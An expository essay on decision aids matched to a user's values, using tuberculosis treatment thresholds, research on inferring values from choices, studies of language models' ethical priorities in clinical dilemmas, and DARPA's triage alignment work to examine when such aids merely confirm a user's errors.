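# Decision aids that share their user's values, and the risk that they confirm the user's biases

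## Decision aids, personal values and the worry about confirmation

A decision aid is software that recommends an option or estimates a risk but leaves the final decision to a person. Doctors use decision aids to choose treatments, recruiters to rank applicants, and courts to estimate the chance that someone will offend again. OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions, particularly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9 per cent of the queries.

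Users can choose or adjust some decision aids to fit their own values. A value here is the weight a person gives to one outcome relative to another, such as sparing a patient side effects relative to catching every case of a disease. An aid that fits its user's values is a value-matched aid. Its advice may also agree with the user's mistakes.

### One patient, two doctors

Suppose a man of forty comes to a clinic with a two-month cough that may be tuberculosis. The laboratory finds no bacteria in his sputum under the microscope, but that does not rule the disease out, and treatment would mean months of antibiotics that can damage the liver. A decision aid combines his symptoms, X-ray and test results and estimates a 35 per cent probability of tuberculosis. Two competent doctors, Dr Sen and Dr Anwar, both accept that figure. Dr Sen thinks missing a case is three times as bad as treating a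 man who does not have the disease, while Dr Anwar thinks the two mistakes are about equally bad. Each has entered her own weighting in the aid's settings, so it advises Dr Sen to treat him and Dr Anwar to wait and do more tests.

Dr Sen and Dr Anwar both calculate correctly but reach different conclusions. If the harm of a needless course of treatment counts as 1, then on Dr Sen's weighting the expected harm is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 for waiting and 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 for treating, so treating is better. On Dr Anwar's weighting, the expected harm is 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 for waiting and still 0.65 for treating, so waiting is better.

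Real doctors do weigh these mistakes differently. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports interviews with physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about this decision. They gave a missed case about three times the weight of a needless treatment, which is Dr Sen's ratio, and most of the weights differed significantly between the three countries. *The threshold model revisited* claims more broadly that physicians probably start treatment at different probabilities of disease, and that this may explain part of the large variation in medical practice. Temperament seems to matter too. One clinician in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of how clinicians use AI information in complex decisions, found it funny that colleagues felt they had to do something when the problem would probably have resolved if they had waited.

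### Why facts alone do not yield a recommendation

*How do physicians decide to treat* divides treatment under uncertainty into two steps. The doctor judges how probable the disease is, and then whether the benefits of treating outweigh the harms. Evidence can in principle settle the probability. It cannot by itself settle how bad a damaged liver is compared with an untreated infection, because that depends on what somebody cares about. (Whether the somebody should be the doctor, the patient or the hospital is a further dispute.)

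Yu, Healey and colleagues note in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024) that medical decision analysis has kept these two ingredients apart since the 1950s. Their example is a fourteen-year-old boy who is short for his age, but not extremely so. His growth hormone peaks at 8 ng/L in a stimulation test; the normal level is above 10 in the United States and above 7 in many other countries. Two years of daily injections might gain him a couple of centimetres or nothing. Yu and colleagues gave this case to the language model GPT-4 and instructed it to take the view of the physician, then the insurer, then the parents. In Harvard Magazine's short retelling, *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommends the hormone from a paediatric endocrinologist's perspective and, for the same patient, produces a scientifically grounded case for refusing it from an insurer's.

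A decision aid's default settings already give some values more weight than others. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and left out quality of life. The ranking could not show which treatment would suit a patient who would give up two months of life to avoid a hard course of chemotherapy.

Some decision aids report only facts. Such an aid might classify a mole as potentially cancerous and leave the doctor to choose between removing it and watching it. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, calls these systems descriptive and argues that they reduce the problem but are not neutral. For example, until 2021, guidelines recommended a version of the standard equation for estimating kidney function that included a term for whether the patient was Black. The developers had added the term for accuracy, but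 hospitals objected that it delayed access to transplants. Yu and colleagues use the episode to show that choosing accuracy as the goal was already a value judgement. Descriptive aids still depend less on their user's values than aids that make recommendations, since Dr Sen and Dr Anwar can both use a figure of 35 per cent but could not both use the same recommendation.

### Selecting an aid and tuning one

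A user can get an aid that shares her values by selecting one or by tuning one. Selecting means choosing among finished products or models. If one language model tends to recommend intervention in hard cases and another tends to recommend waiting, a doctor who picks the model she finds sensible has picked a set of values, perhaps without noticing. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) audited models for such differences in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. The doctor also gets the model's other traits, so the model whose caution she likes may be worse at reading X-rays.

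Tuning changes the recommendations of a single aid. Dr Sen's three-to-one ratio is a setting. She could instead supply past cases with the choices she thinks right, or the aid could remember what she has told it or infer her priorities from her past decisions. In the Moment, a US military research programme on triage, has worked on fitting aids to individual decision-makers, and some commercial products already adapt to their users in milder ways. Kostick-Quenet's *A caution against customized AI in healthcare* lists imaging tools that copy how a particular radiologist prioritises cases, and describes OpenEvidence as adapting to a clinician's queries and preferred sources. These adjustments concern presentation and sources more than values, but the choice of sources can affect which treatment an aid recommends.

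Zeiser favours tuning a decision aid to preferences that the user states or selects, rather than to preferences that the software predicts from data, because a person can endorse only a value she can see. Even a perfect match is not enough for Zeiser if it comes about by accident. Another reason to prefer stated preferences is that a record of past choices mixes the user's values with her mistakes, while a ratio typed into a settings page records only a value. The physicians in the tuberculosis interviews overestimated the mortality of treatment about eightfold. Software that learned from their decisions could mistake the effect of that false belief for a considered dislike of side effects, and advise them accordingly.

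### Three biases that can look the same from outside

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a standard definition in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They may miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error) or act on a wrong instruction (a commission error). Suppose Dr Anwar is inclined to treat, and knows that the patient's brother had tuberculosis last year, which nobody entered in the aid. The aid recommends waiting, and she decides not to treat yet.

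Researchers can measure this by counting how often a correct first judgement gives way to wrong output, an approach that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from an earlier review. Bihorac (2026) describes less direct evidence from a trial in Lahore in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Those with access to accurate advice throughout averaged 84.9 per cent on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. These group averages do not show how many physicians gave up a correct view of their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

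Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence that fits what one already believes, to trust it more, or to give it more weight. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* the typical case is a clinician who gives too much weight to evidence for a presumed diagnosis and ignores the evidence against it. Suppose Dr Anwar has had bronchitis in mind since the patient sat down. The aid recommends waiting, she takes this as a second opinion in her favour, and she never asks about the family. Her situation is close to ideal for the bias. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, lists what strengthens it: firm commitment to the first belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a personal motive for reaching a particular conclusion.

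That last condition overlaps with motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. A person can show confirmation bias with nothing at stake, simply because an idea came to them first. Dr Anwar, however, wants a particular answer, because she told the family yesterday that it was not tuberculosis and would be embarrassed to take it back. When the aid recommends treatment, she decides that she may have set the weight on side effects too low, and she raises it until the recommendation changes.

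In each version the man goes home untreated, and the chart looks the same. The versions differ in what Dr Anwar would have done if the aid had recommended treatment. With automation bias, she would have followed the recommendation because she defers to the machine. With confirmation bias, she would probably have discounted it, and with a motive, she would have looked for a way round it. In both of these cases she is protecting her own view. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* uses a separate term, rejection bias, for dismissing AI advice because it contradicts one's intuition.

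With an ordinary aid, these tendencies sometimes counteract each other. When the output contradicts the doctor's judgement, automation bias inclines her to accept it and confirmation bias inclines her to keep her own view. A value-matched aid contradicts her less often, and when it agrees with her, both biases favour the view she already holds. Health Education England describes the bad outcome as one error compounding another, where the aid confirms the doctor's mistake and she stops looking further.

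### A test for decision confirmation

The central question is whether a value-matched aid supports its user's decision or merely confirms it. Decision confirmation is advice that makes the user surer without having had a real chance of showing the user to be wrong. It differs from what *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) calls decision substitution, where clinicians adopt the output of an opaque system with little assessment of their own and the system in effect decides. In decision confirmation, the doctor still makes the decision and the aid only adds confidence.

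A simple test separates the cases: if the user had been wrong, would the aid's output probably have been different?

Dr Anwar's aid passes, at least for some errors, because it calculates the probability of disease from the patient's data and applies her weighting afterwards. If she had overlooked a worse X-ray, the aid might have put the probability at 70 per cent. Even with her own weighting, waiting would then have had a higher expected loss (0.70) than treating (0.30), and the recommendation would have changed to treating. By contrast, an aid that read her notes and predicted her choice from her past decisions would recommend waiting if the notes suggested bronchitis, whether or not the man had tuberculosis. Zeiser describes a similar system for breast cancer, which predicts what therapy physicians would choose and uses the predicted probabilities as recommendation scores. That system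 learned from many physicians, so it might still surprise any one of them, but a version that had learned from Dr Anwar alone would mostly repeat her own habits.

The answer depends on the kind of error. The aid works only with the data it receives, so it would have caught the overlooked X-ray but could not have caught the unasked question about the brother. Nor can a value-matched aid test the doctor's weighting of the two mistakes, because it takes that weighting as given. When Dr Anwar's aid agrees with her, that is some evidence that she has the facts right, but no evidence that the two mistakes are equally bad. The test includes the word "probably" because no aid catches every error. A hospital could apply the test roughly by taking past cases in which a doctor was wrong and counting how often an aid fitted to that doctor would have recommended something else.

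The argument for matching is that much medical disagreement is legitimate, and an aid ought to respect it. Zeiser holds that a decision is a person's own only if it reflects value judgements she has endorsed, so with an aid fixed at Dr Sen's ratio, Dr Anwar would have to keep overriding it or sign decisions that are not really hers. More likely she would stop opening it and lose the probability estimate, which is the part most able to correct her. Even Kostick-Quenet accepts that uptake depends on trust, and that trust depends partly on whether a system considers the variables a clinician prefers. The argument against matching is that disagreement is useful. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* often adapted an AI plan when it was more aggressive than their usual practice, and a well-matched aid would show them fewer such plans. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes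 well-calibrated reliance as forming one's own hypotheses before consulting the system, treating its output as one item of evidence, and verifying any disagreement. A doctor who follows that advice may still check very little if her aid rarely disagrees with her.

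## Telling a difference of values from an error of judgement

Dr Sen and Dr Anwar disagreed about the man with the cough because they weighed two mistakes differently, and an aid that gave them different advice was working as intended. The case for such an aid depends on its settings reflecting the doctor's values. A doctor who treats fewer patients than her colleagues may dislike side effects more than they do. She may also be underestimating how many of her patients are ill, and her decisions can be the same in either case.

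### The treatment threshold

In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer gave medicine its standard rule for acting on an uncertain diagnosis: treat when the probability of disease is above the treatment threshold, the point beyond which treating is better than not treating. To find the threshold, *The threshold model revisited* compares the outcomes for four patients: sick and treated, sick and untreated, healthy and treated, healthy and untreated. The benefit of treatment, B, is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm, H, is how much worse off a healthy patient is.

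If the probability of disease is p, treating brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. Treating is therefore better when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × B turns this into a rule about the odds of disease:

p / (1 − p) > H / B

Solving for p gives the threshold itself:

p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so nobody has to put an absolute figure on how bad liver damage is. Dr Sen's ratio of 1:3 gives a threshold of 25 per cent, and Dr Anwar's ratio of 1:1 gives 50 per cent. The man's 35 per cent fell between the two.

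A third doctor, Dr Rao, thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, so her threshold for treating is 10 per cent. If a patient has an 18 per cent probability of tuberculosis, then on Dr Rao's weights waiting has an expected harm of 0.18 × 9 = 1.62 and treating has one of 0.82, so an aid with her settings recommends treatment. On Dr Sen's weights, the expected harm of waiting is only 0.18 × 3 = 0.54, so the aid recommends waiting. Both recommendations are defensible, because the two doctors accept the same facts and nothing further about this patient could show that either has the wrong weights.

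The rule assumes that the doctor has no further test to order. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) adds the option of testing first and treating only if the result is positive. The expected loss from this option combines missed cases, false alarms and the burden of the test itself. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of cases, wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy patients and is a tenth as bad for the patient as a needless treatment. For the patient at 18 per cent, the expected loss from testing is then about 0.34 on Dr Rao's weights and 0.24 on Dr Sen's. Both doctors would order the test. Their difference of values matters most when the good tests have run out, or are too slow or dangerous.

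H and B also contain facts. *The threshold model revisited* gives a version of the formula that separates them from the value:

threshold = (relative weight of treatment harm × risk of harm from treatment) / (share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents × risk of harm from the untreated disease)

Only the relative weight a doctor gives to harm from treatment and harm from disease is a value. Suppose treatment seriously harms 2 per cent of the people who take it, the untreated disease seriously harms 25 per cent of those who have it, and treatment prevents four fifths of that harm. A doctor who weighs both harms equally has a treatment threshold of 0.02 / 0.20, or 10 per cent. If she counts harm from her own treatment as two and a half times as bad as harm from the disease, her threshold rises to 25 per cent. It also rises to 25 per cent if she weighs both harms equally but wrongly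 believes that treatment harms 5 per cent of patients. The physicians in the tuberculosis interviews made this sort of mistake about the mortality of treatment.

### How an error comes to look like a value

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses a method that infers a person's weights from her decisions. Its running example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If she follows the threshold rule, software can order her past patients by probability of a heart attack and look for the point at which she starts treating. That point is her threshold, which gives the ratio.

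An observer can learn how someone weighs competing values only from borderline cases. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, however they weighed freedom against public health. Laidlaw and Russell prove how many decisions the software needs to observe, and the number grows as borderline cases become rarer. If a doctor's patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, their formula gives 74 decisions to place her threshold within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If borderline patients are a quarter as common, it gives about 300, which a busy doctor would make fairly soon.

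The proof assumes that both the software and the doctor know the true probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell concede that the software rarely will. For an aid that shares the doctor's values, the bigger problem is that the doctor may not know the true probabilities.

Suppose Dr Rao thinks of tuberculosis as a disease of the poor, and underestimates the odds by a factor of three in patients with office jobs. She still thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, so her threshold for treating is still 10 per cent. When an office worker's true probability is 18 per cent, the odds are about 0.22, but she takes them to be about 0.07, a probability of 7 per cent. That is below her threshold, so she waits. She starts treating office workers only when her own estimate of the odds reaches 1:9, and by then the true odds are 3:9, or 1:3. She therefore treats exactly the office workers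 whom Dr Sen would treat.

The same holds for an error of any size. A doctor who divides the true odds by some factor k treats when the true odds exceed k × H/B. Software can work out only this product from her decisions. More decisions would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't separate k from H/B.

Now suppose an aid learns Dr Rao's values from her records. It estimates the office workers' probabilities correctly, finds that she starts treating them at 25 per cent, and stores a ratio of 1:3. The next office worker arrives with a probability of 18 per cent. The aid recommends waiting, which is what Dr Rao had in mind, and she becomes surer of a decision that is wrong by her own values. Of a thousand such patients, 180 have tuberculosis. On her weights, leaving them all untreated costs 1,620, while treating the whole thousand costs 820. The aid had the right probability and compared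 it with a threshold that contained her mistake. (Triage aids tuned to attributes measured from a person's answers to hard cases raise the same question.)

If an aid stored one ratio for all her patients, its threshold would fall between 10 and 25 per cent, depending on the mix of patients. Some of her error about office workers could then spread to patients she judges correctly.

Laidlaw and Russell do allow for imperfect doctors, such as an emergency doctor under pressure who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. They show that software can still recover her weights exactly under certain conditions, which improves on methods that treat every mistake as random noise. But they assume that she uses the best rule for the evidence she considers, as judged by the true frequencies, whereas Dr Rao considers the patient's job and draws the wrong conclusion from it. Laidlaw and Russell also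 point out that if we assume only that a doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, without specifying how they fall short, even an unlimited number of decisions will not determine her weights.

Differences in skill can also look like differences in values. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated that radiologists regard missing a case of pneumonia as worse than diagnosing one that is not there. A less skilled radiologist who holds that view does best to diagnose more readily, because she is less sure which patients are healthy. Two radiologists with the same values can therefore have different thresholds. Skill explained 39 per cent of the variation in diagnostic decisions. SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, reports that skill explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in missed diagnoses,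 based on more than four million potential cases. An aid that inferred values from diagnosis rates would record the less skilled radiologist as unusually afraid of missing pneumonia. It would keep recommending extra diagnoses even if its own reading of the images had made her caution unnecessary.

### What choices alone can show

Dr Rao's case illustrates a much more general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the actions. They prove that for any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof is almost trivial, since one can always posit a planner that produces the same behaviour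 whatever the person wants.

Dr Rao's treatment of office workers is therefore consistent with her dreading missed cases and misjudging the odds, or with her having Dr Sen's weights and making no mistakes. It is even consistent with her wanting her patients to stay ill but choosing poor ways to bring that about. More observation would not help decide between these explanations, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

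Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour would not be the true one. One of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour is that she wants to do exactly what she does, and reversing both the wants and the planner in the true explanation gives another that is about as simple as the original. Their argument about simplicity is less formal than the rest, since simplicity depends on the language of description and they have no exact definition of a reasonable explanation. To choose between explanations, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want, or how they go wrong, that do not come from watching them. People make these assumptions all the time. A colleague who noticed Dr Rao's pattern would suspect a blind spot, because it would be strange to think that a missed case matters only a third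 as much in an office worker.

The theorem allows absurd planners that no hospital would take seriously, so it doesn't show that a doctor's values can never be learned. But the problem should still worry designers, because it can arise from a single false belief, as it does with Dr Rao, who follows the threshold rule perfectly.

A richer set of choices can help in theory. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a paper in economic theory, starts with choices between options whose results do not depend on the uncertain fact. Those choices identify a person's values, and her other choices then reveal her beliefs. The proof assumes that she chooses as the model describes, and it uses her choice probabilities for every possible pair of options. Clinical records contain nothing like this, because whether a treatment helps always depends on whether the patient has the disease, which the doctor does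 not know.

Even with better choices, the practical gain may be tiny. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested how well a statistical model could recover beliefs and values from choices it had simulated. With realistic numbers of choices, a change in the estimated beliefs could offset a change in the estimated values, so the data barely separated the two. Helzner then added gambles with known probabilities, which in principle identify the values. Compared with the same number of ordinary choices, these gambles narrowed the uncertainty about the values by less than 1 per cent. Another design might do better, but developers should not assume it will.

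### Evidence that separates values from errors

The obvious remedy is to ask the user. If Dr Rao says that she would accept nine needless treatments to avoid one missed case, and the aid has inferred that she would accept three, the difference needs explaining. Medicine has formal methods for asking such questions. In the standard gamble, which Yu and colleagues describe, a person chooses between living for some years in poor health and taking a gamble that leads either to the same number of years in good health or to death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference, and the odds at that point show how much the person values life in the poorer health.

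Yu and colleagues warn that the answers shift with framing and context, and that these methods are hard to use on a large scale. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, researchers have no agreed way to measure a treatment threshold, and the threshold changes as a patient gets better or worse. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a more natural method, in which clinicians weigh the harms intuitively. The wording of the question matters, because a doctor who says how bad "treatment" is may be including a false belief about how often it damages the liver. It would be safer to ask her to compare a damaged liver with an untreated infection, and to get the frequencies from another source.

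To detect Dr Rao's particular error, it would be better to ask her to estimate the probability before the aid shows its own figure, since she might otherwise repeat it. If she estimates 7 per cent for one office worker and the aid estimates 18, that is weak evidence of an error, because she may have noticed something in the room. Fifty gaps in the same direction, all among office workers, would be hard to explain that way.

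The outcomes can then show whose figure was better. Helzner cautions that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because luck plays a part. One office worker who turns out to have tuberculosis does not refute an estimate of 7 per cent. But if Dr Rao gives each of a hundred patients a 7 per cent chance of having it and 18 turn out to have it, her estimates are too low.

Often, though, nobody learns the outcome. *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a set of slides on 246,265 emergency visits, reports a model that predicted which patients had a blockage in the heart. Among the patients doctors tested, the test found a blockage in 1.6 per cent of the lowest-risk group and 52 per cent of the highest-risk group. Yet doctors did not test 45 per cent of the highest-risk group. A doctor who tests the lowest-risk patients and skips the highest-risk ones cannot be applying a single risk threshold.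 But the figures pool many doctors, so they don't show whether any one doctor did this. According to the slides, a doctor may also have had good reasons not to test, such as symptoms missing from the model's data. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* distinguishes how readily a doctor tests any given patient from how well she selects the patients to test. The first may reflect her values, whereas poor selection looks more like an error.

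Economists have worked on the same problem for judges and employers. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) sets out conditions under which records of decisions and outcomes can reveal systematic prediction mistakes, and derives a statistical test for them. Without such conditions, anyone who criticised a judge's decisions could be told that the judge knew something missing from the data or cared about something else.

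Comparing groups of patients takes less work because it needs no new questions. Laidlaw and Russell suggest fitting a separate ratio for each group, for example patients with and without insurance, and treating unequal ratios as a sign of unfairness. For Dr Rao this would give 1:3 for office workers and 1:9 for everyone else. The ratios would not show why she treated the groups differently, since her stereotype about office workers would produce the same gap as indifference to them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, count both preferences and inaccurate stereotypes as sources of racial bias. Some gaps are legitimate, as when a drug is more dangerous in pregnancy. The comparison would also not detect an error that affected all her patients equally, such as underrating tuberculosis in every group, because there would be no gap.

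A hospital could settle part of this by ruling that a patient's job must never change the weight given to a missed case. Any gap between office workers and others that remained after accounting for real differences in benefit and harm would then count as an error. This rule is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. It seems a good one, but the hospital would have to defend it as a moral position rather than as a finding from the data.

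### Showing the probability and leaving the threshold open

None of this justifies giving every aid a fixed threshold. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) uses the example of Watson for Oncology to argue for "value-flexible" AI. She warns that medicine risks sliding back towards paternalism if an aid's value judgements are fixed and hidden. A flexible aid would respond to each patient's values and treatment goals, and could help the doctor and patient discuss them.

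A fixed setting can hide a value judgement. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes an aid that recommends follow-up only when the probability of cancer exceeds, say, 80 per cent. The threshold formula converts this to odds of 4:1, so the aid in effect treats a needless follow-up as four times as bad as failing to follow up a cancer. The programmer may never have intended that judgement, and few patients would agree with it.

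The article reports a proposal by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors for an aid that would show the doctor the probability of disease and let the doctor set the threshold based on the patient's wishes. Patients would first fill in a short survey, which might ask whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour or risk missing a cancerous one. A patient who is very averse to treatment might get a threshold of 90 per cent, a ratio of 9:1. Creel and her co-authors also accept an aid that applies the patient's threshold itself and makes a recommendation, provided that a clinician can overturn it, although Stanford HAI presents the first design as the only one they recommend.

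This display would have greatly improved the chance of saving Dr Rao's office worker. The 18 per cent on the screen does not come from her past choices, so her stereotype cannot lower it. She expected 7 per cent and her threshold is 10, so she can see from the figure that, on her own values, she should treat. By the test for decision confirmation, the display could have shown her that she was wrong, which the aid that learned from her records could not.

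She still has to use the figure. She may decide that the software exaggerates the risk in people like this man and carry on with her 7 per cent. There is also some evidence that a doctor can see a figure of 18 per cent, know that her threshold is 10, and still wait. *How do physicians decide to treat* gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. The instructions included the probability above which they should treat, and the lung cases stated the probability of a clot. The participants treated less often when the threshold was higher, as expected, but a model that combined calculation with intuition and regret fitted their choices better than calculation alone. Some of this departure from calculation may be legitimate, since wanting to avoid regret is arguably a value.

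The error can also enter when doctor and patient set the threshold themselves. Suppose Dr Rao accepts the 18 per cent but feels treatment would be excessive for this man. She tells him the drugs are hard on the liver, he says he would rather not take them, and they settle on a threshold of 25 per cent. The notes now record a patient's preference. If she has exaggerated the danger to the liver, his preference depends on her mistake, and software that later learned from thresholds like his would learn the error again.

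The other design that Creel and her co-authors accept does better on this point. If the man completes the survey before he meets Dr Rao, with accurate figures for the side effects in front of him, and the aid applies his threshold, then her disagreement has to appear as an override. Somebody can count the overrides and see that they cluster among office workers. But a recommendation is easier to follow without thinking than a bare probability, so this design increases the risk of automation bias.

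Both designs depend on the 18 per cent being right. If the software was trained on records from a hospital where doctors like Dr Rao seldom tested office workers, many of those workers' infections were never recorded as tuberculosis. The screen might then show 7 per cent, and Dr Rao would have no reason to doubt it.

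## How an aid comes to share one person's values

Dr Rao's aid took its threshold from her records and copied her mistake along with her values. A doctor can also get an aid that shares her values without providing any records, by choosing a language model whose advice already suits her.

### Picking a model that already agrees

According to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026). The paper describes a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses oral supplements, and after 24 hours she is eating no more than before, though her weight is stable. The question is whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47 per cent put the duty to protect her autonomy first, and 53 per cent put the duty to prevent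 imminent harm first. Fourteen language models also gave differing answers, which ranged from forcing the tube to deferring to her or watching and waiting, and some answers mentioned legal liability. A doctor who tried a few of these models on this case could probably find one whose answer matched the doctor's own view.

A model's agreement with a person on one case would mean little if the model answered differently the next day. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, tested how consistently models answer 50 clinical dilemmas. A language model drafted each case, one physician edited or approved it, and another reviewed it blind. Every case offers two courses of action, each with an ethical drawback. For example, holding a psychiatric patient against his will may keep him safe but overrides his autonomy. Twenty physicians each answered every case once,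 and twelve models each answered every case ten times, on a setting that lets their answers vary.

The physicians disagreed so much that in 21 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. Each model, by contrast, gave mostly consistent answers. In 82 per cent of the cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers reworded the value-laden sentences in a case, fewer than 9 per cent of the answers changed, compared with 3 per cent when they repeated the case unchanged. When they reversed the values in those sentences, 23 per cent changed.

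Chandak and colleagues treat this consistency as a failure to represent medical disagreement. The comparison with physicians is slightly unfair, because nobody asked a physician the same question ten times, and a single doctor might be just as consistent. But consistency appeals to someone choosing a model, because if she likes its answers this month, she will probably like them next month.

To work out what each model cared about, the researchers labelled every option by whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or leaves alone (0) each of four principles: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then fitted four weights to each model's choices:

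log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

Each Δ is option 1's label for a principle minus option 2's. If option 1 promotes autonomy and option 2 violates it, Δ_A is 2, and a model that keeps choosing options that promote autonomy over ones that violate it gets a large w_A. The last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

Autonomy's share was 44.4 per cent in the physicians' pooled answers. In three models, GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, it was between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent, and these three differed from the physicians' consensus more than nearly any individual physician did. The other nine models fell within the physicians' range. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles, was 0.092 between two models and 0.109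 between two physicians, and the difference between those averages was not statistically significant.

These weights come from choices alone, so they have the same problem as Dr Rao's records. A model whose predictions were too pessimistic about how patients fare after a forced admission would look like a model that gave autonomy a high weight. Still, the weights vary enough between models for doctors with quite different priorities to each find one that matches their own.

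They may not notice that they have done so. Before recommending anything, the models mentioned on average 86 per cent of the values at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. A doctor who reads such an answer sees a fair discussion, and she would have to try many cases to see that the model nearly always favours the same side.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, found a similar spread on a cruder measure. Four models each made recommendations in two cases, one heart and one cancer, without being told what the patient wanted, and rated how aggressive each recommendation was from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro 2.0. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because there were only two cases and the models graded themselves. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on the heart case and 3 on the cancer case. If that pattern held up, a model that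 suited a doctor in one specialty might not suit her in another. The match also might not last, since Chandak and colleagues warn that a model's priorities may shift when its developer releases a new version.

### Measuring a medic's tendencies

Tuning starts from the person instead. The most developed attempt is In the Moment, the triage programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that developers usually train and test an algorithm against correct answers, such as the right response to a stop sign. In battlefield triage, however, experienced people disagree, and there is often no right answer.

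The programme borrowed its solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of a tumour or an organ in slightly different places, so researchers compare an algorithm's line with the range of lines that experts draw. If it falls within that range, the algorithm counts as comparable to a human. In the Moment similarly set out to collect decisions from trusted people, measure what distinguishes those people, and see where an algorithm falls among them. This standard can show that an aid decides as some expert would, but it can't expose a mistake that all the experts share.

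What distinguishes the people is a set of decision-maker attributes, meaning measured tendencies in how they decide hard cases. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define the four in the programme's evaluation:

- Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far she ranks them by their closeness to her own unit.
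- Personal safety is how much priority she gives to her own safety when there is danger.
- Search or stay is how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has.

The evaluators recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics. Each participant answered hard triage questions, and the evaluators used the answers to score her on each attribute. Those scores can serve as the target profile for an aid. A language model must then be made to choose as someone with that profile would.

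### Steering a model with instructions

The easiest way to give an aid one person's values is to describe that person to the model. For example, *DecisionFlow* (2025) tells the model in a triage task that "the decision-making process is characterized by high risk aversion".

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tried this on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and risk aversion. An instruction has to compete with whatever the model would have chosen anyway. So they asked the model five times with the instruction they wanted and five times with its opposite, and subtracted one set of votes from the other:

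score of an option = votes under the wanted instruction − votes under the opposite instruction

Suppose the aid should show high fairness, but the model leans towards patient A under either instruction. It picks A three times and B twice when told to be fair, and A all five times when told to be unfair. Subtracting the second count from the first for each patient removes the model's habitual preference for A. A scores 3 − 5 = −2 and B scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the aid recommends B.

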